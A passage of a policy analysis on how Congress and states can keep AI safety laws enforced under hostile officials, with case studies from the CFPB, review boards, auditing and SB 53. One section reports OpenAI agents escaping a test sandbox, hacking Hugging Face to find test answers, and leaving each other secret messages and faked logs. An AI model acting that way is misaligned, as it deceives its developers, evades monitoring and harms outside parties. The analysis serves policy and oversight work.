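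The Court left a few possibilities open, but most are of little use for AI safety. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to uphold removal protection for Federal Reserve governors. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Roberts relied on the founders' belief that monetary policy should be free from political interference. No such history supports protecting an AI agency. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". The Court also didn't decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court. A protected tribunal could set penalties for AI violations, but only if someone brought it a case.

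Bodies that only investigate and inform are more promising. The opinion contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had described as aids to Congress's own work. It doesn't say that Congress can protect the people who hold these investigative and informative powers, but it leaves room to argue that it can. Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion.

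Congress might also try protecting junior officials from removal, such as a chief inspector whom a department head appoints. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court didn't address these "inferior officers", and that two older decisions allowed Congress to restrict their removal. But the president could still replace the department head, who would supervise the inspector's work.

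Including removal protection anyway would be risky, because courts normally strike out the invalid protection and leave the rest of the agency's powers intact. The president could then fire a powerful AI commissioner at will. Slaughter's protection also did little to help her while it was in force. She was out of office for most of the fifteen months her case took, and by then the Court had issued emergency orders letting the president dismiss members of several other agencies, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts.

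The bill can instead say what happens if the protection fails. For example:

> If a court holds that the President may remove the Commissioner at will, the Commissioner's powers to grant exemptions and postpone deadlines end on the date of the judgment.

The duties on companies would survive, and the official would lose the easiest ways to weaken them.

The Congressional Research Service lists other tools Congress still has. Congress can require a minimum number of members (a quorum) before a commission acts, or require a supermajority vote so that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. These rules restrain an agency that wants to do too much, but they mostly backfire against a hostile enforcer because they make it easier to do nothing. After President Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board could not decide cases until December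 because it lacked the required three members.

Supermajorities would work better on decisions that weaken a rule. A bill could require four votes on a five-seat commission to grant an exemption, close an investigation or settle a case. The threshold should stay at four even when seats are empty, or the president could fire the dissenters and let the remaining members decide. The requirement wouldn't make the commission open an investigation, though.

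| Element | Can Congress give it to a federal enforcer? | What a hostile president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Yes, with Senate consent and required qualifications | Leave posts empty or use acting officials |
| Fixed terms | Yes | End them early |
| Removal protection | No, if the official makes rules, decides cases in-house or sues; uncertain if the official only investigates | Dismiss officials at will |
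| Funding outside annual appropriations | Yes | Appoint a head who doesn't want the money |
| Power to sue in its own name | Yes | Order it not to sue, or dismiss a head who does |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Order it not to investigate |

*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't restrict state legislatures. California's privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. Whoever appoints a member can dismiss them, but none of the appointers controls a majority. The ballot measure gave the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the legislature can amend the measure only in ways that further its purpose. The agency can fine companies itself. A state that gave a similar board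 power to enforce its frontier AI law alongside the attorney general would no longer depend on one official.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the president dismiss the director only for cause and gave the bureau funding that didn't depend on annual appropriations. The Supreme Court struck down the removal protection in 2020. At the start of 2025, the bureau still had independent funding, but the president could fire its director at will. This makes it a good test of the protections Congress can still use.

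President Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, on 1 February 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting head a week later. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), from Congress's audit office, describes stop-work orders, closed examinations of companies, and canceled contracts and enforcement cases. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication that covered the audit, the bureau dropped 17 of its 34 active enforcement actions between February and August 2025. It planned to cut about 88% of its workforce, including 80% of the enforcement division.

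The bureau's leaders defended this as a correction. Its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, wrote in a letter that GAO reproduced in *CFPB Reorganization Efforts* that the bureau had targeted companies it disliked, such as payday lenders, and extracted millions of dollars without showing harm to consumers. He added that Congress had endorsed a smaller bureau by cutting its funding. His point about funding is fair, but Congress had not repealed the bureau's duties.

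A federal employees' union and consumer groups sued to stop the layoffs. In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson barred the mass terminations, finding that officials were trying to close an agency that only Congress could abolish. An appeals panel threw out her order in August but delayed the effect of its ruling, and in December the full court set the panel's ruling aside. The administration presented a milder plan in March 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported that on 19 June the appeals court refused to let those cuts begin and sent the plan to Jackson without setting a deadline.

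The court orders blocked the layoffs, but the staff shrank anyway. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, puts the bureau's headcount at 1,758 in late 2024, 1,421 a year later and 1,174 in March 2026, a fall of one-third. Vought had wanted as few as 207 employees and later proposed 556. In May the bureau said it would reassign everyone to Washington, and Reuters noted that this was likely to make more people resign.

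The bureau's funding was also in dispute. Each quarter, the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Fed must pay it, up to a yearly cap. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) shows that Biden-era officials made all of the bureau's funding requests for the 2025 fiscal year, which totaled $494 million. Vought requested nothing more that year and ran the bureau on its reserves. In July 2025, Congress cut the year's cap from $823 million to $446 million.

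In November the Justice Department (2025) gave the bureau a legal reason to stop requesting money from the Fed. Under the statute, the money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings", and the department concluded that "earnings" means profits. The Fed had been operating at a loss since 2023, so on this reading there was nothing to draw. The bureau told Jackson's court that it expected to run out of money in early 2026, according to the court's 30 December opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

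Jackson held that "earnings" means revenue and that the supposed shortage didn't excuse the bureau from obeying her earlier order. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) objects that her reading raises a problem under the Constitution's rule that public money needs an appropriation. Vought gave in on 9 January, and a week later the bureau had received $145 million, according to Law360's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026). A second judge, Edward Davila, ordered the bureau to keep requesting what its director finds necessary. His order has no end date, according to Mondaq's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds*. On 28 September a third judge called the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

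Independent funding helped keep the bureau open, but it couldn't make Vought spend money on cases. The bureau's next request was for $75.8 million. Together with the $145 million, that came to less than half of the 2026 cap of roughly $467 million. Congress designed the arrangement to stop legislators from cutting off the bureau's money, but it also let the bureau's director do so by requesting less.

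A drafter can fix part of this by making the payment automatic. An AI safety office could receive a fixed sum on the first day of each quarter without anyone requesting it. Fees on large frontier developers would be a safer source than another body's "earnings", since the bill can state the amount. The bill could also reserve part of the money for technical staff. Even with these provisions, the office could still choose not to sue anyone.

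The power to sue was the safeguard that failed most clearly. The bureau still had that power in 2025, but its acting head decided how to use it, and the rulings on staff and funding didn't revive the abandoned cases. States took over a few of them.

The most effective protection combined duties that the statute had assigned to the bureau with plaintiffs who had an obvious injury. The employees were about to lose their jobs, so they had a much stronger claim to standing than most people who want a law enforced. An AI bill could therefore require its office to perform specific tasks, such as reviewing every incident report within 30 days, and name the people who may sue if the office stops doing them. This protection could still fail, because the panel that ruled in August 2025 thought the employees should have taken their complaints through the civil service's own system, and another court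 may agree.

### Two review boards

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents and published its findings. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up under a general power to form advisory committees. Its members came from government and technology companies. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

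On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees. The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. The Biden administration had asked Congress to establish the board in statute, but Congress hadn't, so a memo was enough to end its work.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Congress has required it to do so since the 1960s, and a 1974 law separated it from the Transportation Department, whose decisions it often has to examine. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and although it can't order safety changes, the department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Its five members need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms, and no more than three can be from the same party.

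President Trump fired the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, despite a statutory limit on removing members. That summer the board still held public hearings on the January collision near Washington that killed 67 people, and questioned Federal Aviation Administration officials about their part in it. A president would need Congress to close the board, but could do a lot of damage by firing more members, because the board needs a quorum.

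The comparison is imperfect because the transportation board has decades of public trust and plane crashes are hard to ignore. Microsoft's critics and defenders could argue about the cyber board, but few voters had heard of it. Still, the difference in legal form is probably enough to explain why the cyber board disappeared in a day and the transportation board didn't.

An AI incident board with its own statute would be a good addition to a bill. If it only investigated incidents and published its findings, its members would have a better chance of staying protected from removal than an enforcer's would. Even the National Transportation Safety Board may have too much power to qualify for that protection, because it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licenses. An AI board should therefore have no such duties. It couldn't fine anyone, so it would supplement an enforcer by giving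 attorneys general and the public an account of what went wrong.

### Private verifiers

A government can order an agency to stop working more easily than it can order a private company to. This is one attraction of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more general version, in which governments set the outcomes they want and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies and given the developers they certified a defense against some injury suits. The bill didn't pass that year.

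If a hostile attorney general takes office after several IVOs are licensed, those IVOs will still have paid staff, active contracts, and expertise that a government office might lose. But if developers hire IVOs only to avoid a penalty, they may stop once they no longer expect one. A defense against private suits gives developers another reason to hire them, because injured people can sue no matter who is attorney general. Insurers and large customers could also require an IVO's report.

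Government control of the license is a weakness, because a hostile licensing office could approve nobody, revoke the strictest IVO's license, or approve a firm that passes every developer. Approving a lax firm would do the most harm if certification came with a legal defense, since a worthless report would then protect a careless developer from its victims' lawsuits. A bill can set the licensing standards itself, make licenses last five years, and allow early revocation only if the office proves misconduct to a court. It could also accept licenses from other states with equivalent standards, so that no single office could shut down the system.

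A federal law that gives an IVO too much power may be unconstitutional. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write national horse-racing rules with too little supervision by the FTC, and Congress responded by giving the agency more control. In an AI bill, more government control would bring back the problem that IVOs are meant to avoid. An IVO that only reports its findings carries less constitutional risk than one that decides whether a company may release a model.

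The other weakness is that developers choose and pay the IVO. The same arrangement has a discouraging history in financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to expose. Accounting firms mostly policed themselves at the time. The large ones reviewed each other's work, under an oversight board that the profession funded. When that board planned to examine whether firms were following the rules on independence, the profession refused to pay for the examination.

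The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed much of this. Independent directors on a company's audit committee, rather than its managers, now hire the auditor. The act bans auditors from doing most consulting for their audit clients and requires the lead partner to rotate off after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded by fees on public companies.

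Inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the board inspect these auditors and others didn't. Auditors who could be inspected more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, the board found in 2023 that about 46% of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, although it chooses many of them because they look risky.

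Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when they don't, in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 factories that needed yearly environmental audits. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and re-tested some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

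Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The regulator also had to be willing to act on the reports, at least sometimes.

An AI bill could copy most of this. All large developers would pay into one fund, a lottery would assign an IVO to each of them, and a second IVO would repeat a sample of the tests. Developers will rightly object that a random verifier may not understand their systems and that more outsiders would see valuable secrets. Limiting the lottery to qualified firms and keeping each assignment for three years should reduce both problems. Who chooses the verifier matters even more in AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. If developers choose, an IVO with five equal clients risks losing a fifth of its income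 when it fails one of them.

The body that inspects the IVOs can become hostile too. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting board's members, approves its budget and can dismiss them. A Democratic majority removed the board's chair in 2021, and in 2025 the commission's Republican chair asked the next board chair to resign. Audits continued each time because companies still had to file audited accounts. A bill that requires a public IVO report before each major release would likewise keep the reports coming, though it might take some time for anyone to notice if they got worse.

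### The European Commission as sole enforcer

The European Union (EU) has given its central executive, the European Commission, exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, pose such a risk. Developers of these models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

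The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

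Before it could fine anyone, the Commission relied on guidance and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and companies that had not signed might have to answer more questions. By early December 2026 it had held its full powers for only four months, too short a time to judge its willingness to enforce the rules from the number of fines.

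The Commission has some independence. Its members serve five-year terms and may not take instructions from any government, and removing them as a group takes a two-thirds vote in the European Parliament. But the AI Office, which does the enforcement work, is part of the Commission's ordinary staff and has no separate protection. The Commission also negotiates trade deals and proposes laws to help European industry, so it may have reasons to leave a company alone. Foreign governments can also apply pressure. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under a different law, and weeks later the United States barred a former commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the country.

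Others can do several things if the Commission doesn't act, but none of them can take over its role:

- National regulators can ask it to use its powers.
- A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model.
- Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against the developer.
- Member states and the Parliament can sue it in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, though they would first have to show that it had a duty to act and not just a choice.

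An ordinary citizen would struggle to bring that last kind of case. National authorities can still use other laws, as Italy's privacy regulator did when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The act also lets consumer organizations seek injunctions over violations that harm consumers collectively, and such an injunction might apply to a model developer. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will cover software, so injured people should find it easier to claim compensation.

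Ireland's record on enforcing privacy law shows why the lack of a substitute matters. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the country where a company has its main European office leads most cross-border cases. That country is Ireland for Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, and Ireland's economy depends heavily on such companies. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed this kind of criticism, and it has since imposed some of the largest privacy fines in Europe.

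But regulators in other countries forced several of those fines up. The GDPR lets them object to a draft decision, and a board of all the national regulators can then overrule it. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The board insisted on one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

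This safeguard works only if the lead regulator produces a draft to object to. An Austrian campaigner's group complained about Facebook's and Instagram's advertising on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the final decisions came more than four years later. But the law has an emergency procedure, which Norway used in 2023 to ban some of Meta's targeted advertising in Norway for three months. Norway then persuaded the European board to extend the ban across the continent.

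Irish delays were probably one reason the EU preferred a central enforcer for its newer technology laws. The Commission isn't competing to host Meta's headquarters, so it should be less reluctant to act against the company than a small country that is. But if the Commission does become reluctant, no board can overrule it and no national regulator can step in as Norway's did. An American drafter who copies the European model should keep its large fines and strong investigative powers, and add a second public enforcer who can act if the first has done nothing for six months.

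## Keep information flowing when nobody is enforcing

A second enforcer, a private plaintiff, or an attorney general who takes office four years later can act only if they know what happened. The environmental groups that sued factories in the early 1980s won because the factories had to file discharge reports that anyone could read. A reporting duty can therefore be worth having even while nobody punishes the violations it reveals, as long as the evidence reaches someone who will eventually use it.

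### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Each year, a factory with at least ten full-time employees must report how much of each listed chemical it released into the air, water or land or sent elsewhere for disposal. It must report a chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it that year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The factory sends the report to both the EPA and the state, and the EPA must put the data in a public database.

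The law doesn't limit releases, so a company that reports truthfully can pollute as much as its permits allow. But companies still lost money when the EPA published the first national data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) compared the share prices of 436 publicly traded companies that day with what the wider market would have predicted. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. That is more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation, and no official had to bring a case.

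Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries did. But investors may have expected those companies to face lawsuits and new regulation, in which case part of the effect depended on enforcement.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in the inventory's first decade or so, but how much of that drop was real is disputed. Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a factory can report a large cut just by changing the formula it uses for the estimate. Critics called these "phantom reductions". De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, companies had reported far larger drops than the monitors showed.

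The thresholds also distort the totals. A factory that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report, so its releases drop out of the data although it still emits almost as much. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Other laws, especially the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, were also forcing companies to cut some of the same chemicals.

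The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than the official figures suggest. Anyone can check a factory's reports by putting a monitor downwind, but outsiders have no comparable way to check what a developer writes about a model it uses only internally. An AI reporting law therefore needs some independent checking, such as Illinois's yearly audit, or the published numbers may improve faster than safety does.

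### A reporting program that the agency can end

Officials have tried to weaken the Toxics Release Inventory. In December 2006 the EPA let more factories file a short form without release figures, arguing that this would save them paperwork. Twelve states sued, and Congress restored the old requirements in 2009. The EPA could trim the program but not end it, because Congress had written the duty to report and the default thresholds into the statute.

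The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program had a much weaker legal basis. In a December 2007 spending law, Congress told the agency to write a rule requiring companies to report their emissions, but let it choose the thresholds. The EPA issued the rule in 2009, relying mostly on sections of the Clean Air Act under which it "may" demand information. About 8,000 facilities and fuel suppliers eventually filed reports each year, and the public could look up any of them.

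In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most of these sources. The proposal would keep the requirement for parts of the oil and gas industry but suspend it until 2034. Congress had tied oil and gas reporting to a methane fee in a 2022 statute and recently postponed the fee to 2034. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, called the program red tape that did nothing to improve air quality, and the EPA estimated that companies would save up to $2.4 billion. Reporting doesn't clean the air by itself, but states and investors also used the data, and a later administration can't fully reconstruct the figures for missing years.

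Despite the proposal, companies must keep reporting until a final rule takes effect, so anyone citing the program as a working model should first check the Federal Register for one. Whatever the outcome, reporting was best protected for sources that Congress had required to report by statute. SB 53 is closer to the Toxics Release Inventory in this respect, because its reporting duties are in the law itself.

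### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required extra safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

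OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

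The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally answer this way, and a hostile prosecutor could give the same answer. If California's one-year limit on suing for penalties applies, the state has until early February 2027 to sue over the release.

The Midas Project identified a possible violation by OpenAI without a subpoena or a source inside the company. It compared two documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish, a safety framework and a report on a new model. The group couldn't settle whether a violation had occurred, because OpenAI holds the test results that would show how autonomous the model was. A better-drafted law would have helped the group as much as more disclosure. A bill could require the report on a new model to list every safeguard that the framework makes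 mandatory at the model's risk level and state whether the developer applied each one.

Outsiders can't always tell whether the law covers a company. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. In January the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* had described OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Developers usually keep their training computation secret, so each should have to declare every year whether it has crossed the law's threshold.

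### Why the Hugging Face hack didn't have to be reported

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

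About 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and there was none on the necessary scale. The fourth is the deception category, which has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through them one at a time:

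- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** They thought this arguable, because the agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task. A later investigation strengthened the case by finding that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** This was probably met. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and nobody designed it to produce deception or an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the safety test that OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording favors the narrower reading.
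- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy. A costly but limited break-in is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

State officials agreed that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office added that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable in general, but few incidents seem likely to interest the state more than this one. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably wouldn't have covered it either.

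The gap doesn't seem to reflect hostility, since the office had a plausible reading of a narrow text. But a hostile office could use the same vague conditions to tell developers that almost nothing is reportable. The conditions also depend on whether a model deceived its developer and how much risk that revealed. Answering those questions usually takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to start.

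The public depended on OpenAI's cooperation for what it did learn. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the episode but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI then called for tougher rules in a law it had once opposed.

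A better trigger would describe events that a developer can recognize immediately:

> A frontier developer must report any event in which a frontier model, without the developer's authorization, gains access to a computer system outside its assigned environment, disables or falsifies monitoring, or copies its own weights, whether or not harm results.

This clause would have covered the Hugging Face hack as soon as the agents moved beyond the sandbox. Its weakness is that it could require too many reports, because models often try to cheat on difficult tests and a busy laboratory might record many small escapes. Developers could report events that stay within their own network as a quarterly total with brief descriptions, and report each event that reaches someone else's system individually.

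Arnold and Llerena would go further and give an agency power to refine what counts as an incident. They are right that the list of incidents will become outdated. But a hostile agency could use that power to shrink the list, so the bill should let the agency add events but not remove them.

### Who gets the report, and for how long

Once a bill has defined the incident, it must specify where the report goes. The main forms of reporting differ in who can use the reports when the responsible agency does nothing.

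| Form | Who can still use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to one agency | Nobody, unless the agency shares it | One office can bury it |
| Confidential report to several offices | Any recipient willing to act | More places from which secrets can leak |
| Report to government, published after a delay | Anyone, once the delay ends | Comes too late for an urgent danger |
| Document the developer publishes | Anyone who saves a copy | The developer chooses the wording |
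| Records the developer must keep | Anyone who later gets a court order or subpoena | Useless until someone asks |

California mostly uses the first form for incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and says it "may" pass them to other state agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The office doesn't have to tell the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty. Illinois avoids this by also sending reports to its attorney general. California accepts incident reports from the public too, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the office doesn't have to review these reports.

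Some secrecy is justified. A report might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a developer that expects its report to make the news will write as little as possible. Aviation has long had a confidential reporting system for this reason. NASA collects pilots' accounts of near misses and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the accounts to punish them. Pilots file tens of thousands of these reports a year, probably far more than they would if each one could end a career.

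An AI law can use both approaches. Reports of minor events could stay confidential and be published only as totals. A report of a serious incident could go at once to the receiving agency, the attorney general and a legislative committee, then become public after 180 days with trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws removed. The developer should have to post the public version on its own website, because a hostile official could keep an agency from publishing it by leaving the file in a queue.

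Arnold and Llerena also want states to share what they learn with federal agencies and close allies, and they criticize the limits some state laws put on sharing reports about internal use. One hostile office also could not control a copy held by another government.

The reports also need more detail. SB 53's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A successor who opened such a report three years later would learn that something had happened but would have little evidence of a violation. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company noticed the escape, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings.

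Most of that evidence is in logs, and companies routinely delete logs. SB 53 requires developers who redact a document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it has no general rule on keeping test results or incident records. Records should be kept for at least as long as the time allowed for suing, since a ten-year deadline is little use if the logs are deleted after two. Keeping every log from thousands of agents would be expensive, so the duty could cover the final results of required tests and everything connected with a reportable event. It should also apply to models the developer never releases.

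### Turning a published promise into evidence

A published safety promise can support a lawsuit even if nobody enforces the AI law that required it, because federal and state consumer-protection laws prohibit deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's standard, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices. The enforcer generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

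The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement by holding companies to their own privacy policies. In 2002 it charged Microsoft with overstating the security of Passport, a service that stored people's passwords and card details. The commission didn't allege that anyone had broken into it. A developer that says it monitors every test continuously could likewise be liable if its logs show that it didn't, even if nothing went wrong.

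California is making a version of this argument over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while for several weeks it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and its title page doesn't mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law gives the state four years to sue and has no computing threshold. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many violations if a statement misled many customers.

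Every state has a law of this kind, and attorneys general from both parties use them. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, relying partly on the state's deceptive-practices law. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. After the Hugging Face hack, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection statutes (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Some officials who would never vote for a frontier AI law are evidently willing to punish an AI company for breaking its promises.

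Securities law gives investors a similar claim. They can sue if a company misled the market with a false statement about something important to investors and they lost money when the truth emerged. They usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, but generally not if the statement was in the registration documents for a new share offering. Investors who have lost money rarely have trouble establishing standing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue as well. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes.

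Under both bodies of law, a company can avoid liability by promising less or by making statements too vague to be false, such as "We take safety seriously." A statute that requires a framework covering specific topics makes silence harder. Investor suits also depend on a fall in the share price, so they won't help if investors never learn of a danger the company hid, or learn of it and don't care. These suits work best as a backup way to enforce claims that a developer has chosen to make prominently.

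A bill should preserve these older laws, as SB 53 does in a clause that leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

### Employees who know what happened

Employees may know what a company left out of its documents. SB 53's whistleblower protections come in two layers. One is California's general labor law, which the Institute for Law & AI explains already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, now including violations of SB 53. An engineer who learns that the company never reported a serious incident is therefore protected in telling the attorney general.

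The second layer covers dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition might include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The danger must also meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The institute points out that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths would apparently not be protected.

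Developers often hire contractors to attack models and look for dangerous abilities, but neither contractors nor outside evaluators have any protection. They may see the most alarming results, and a company can easily end their contracts.

The remedies for retaliation are mixed. An employee who sues must show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company then faces a demanding standard, because it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also issue a quick injunction and award legal fees. But the state's administrative fine is only $10,000, and Tech Policy Press complains that the law doesn't provide compensatory or punitive damages and that its unclear remedies will cause further litigation. The institute thinks damages would be available, and SB 53 does preserve remedies under other laws, so the critics may be too pessimistic,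 but the uncertainty won't reassure an engineer deciding whether to risk a career.

A protected report can still lead to no action, because it goes to the attorney general or a federal authority, is exempt from public-records requests, and obliges nobody to act. The European Union's whistleblower directive addresses this by protecting someone who goes public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. An American bill could protect disclosure to a legislative committee or another state's attorney general from the start, and to the press after a similar wait. It could still prohibit disclosing details that would help an attacker at every stage.

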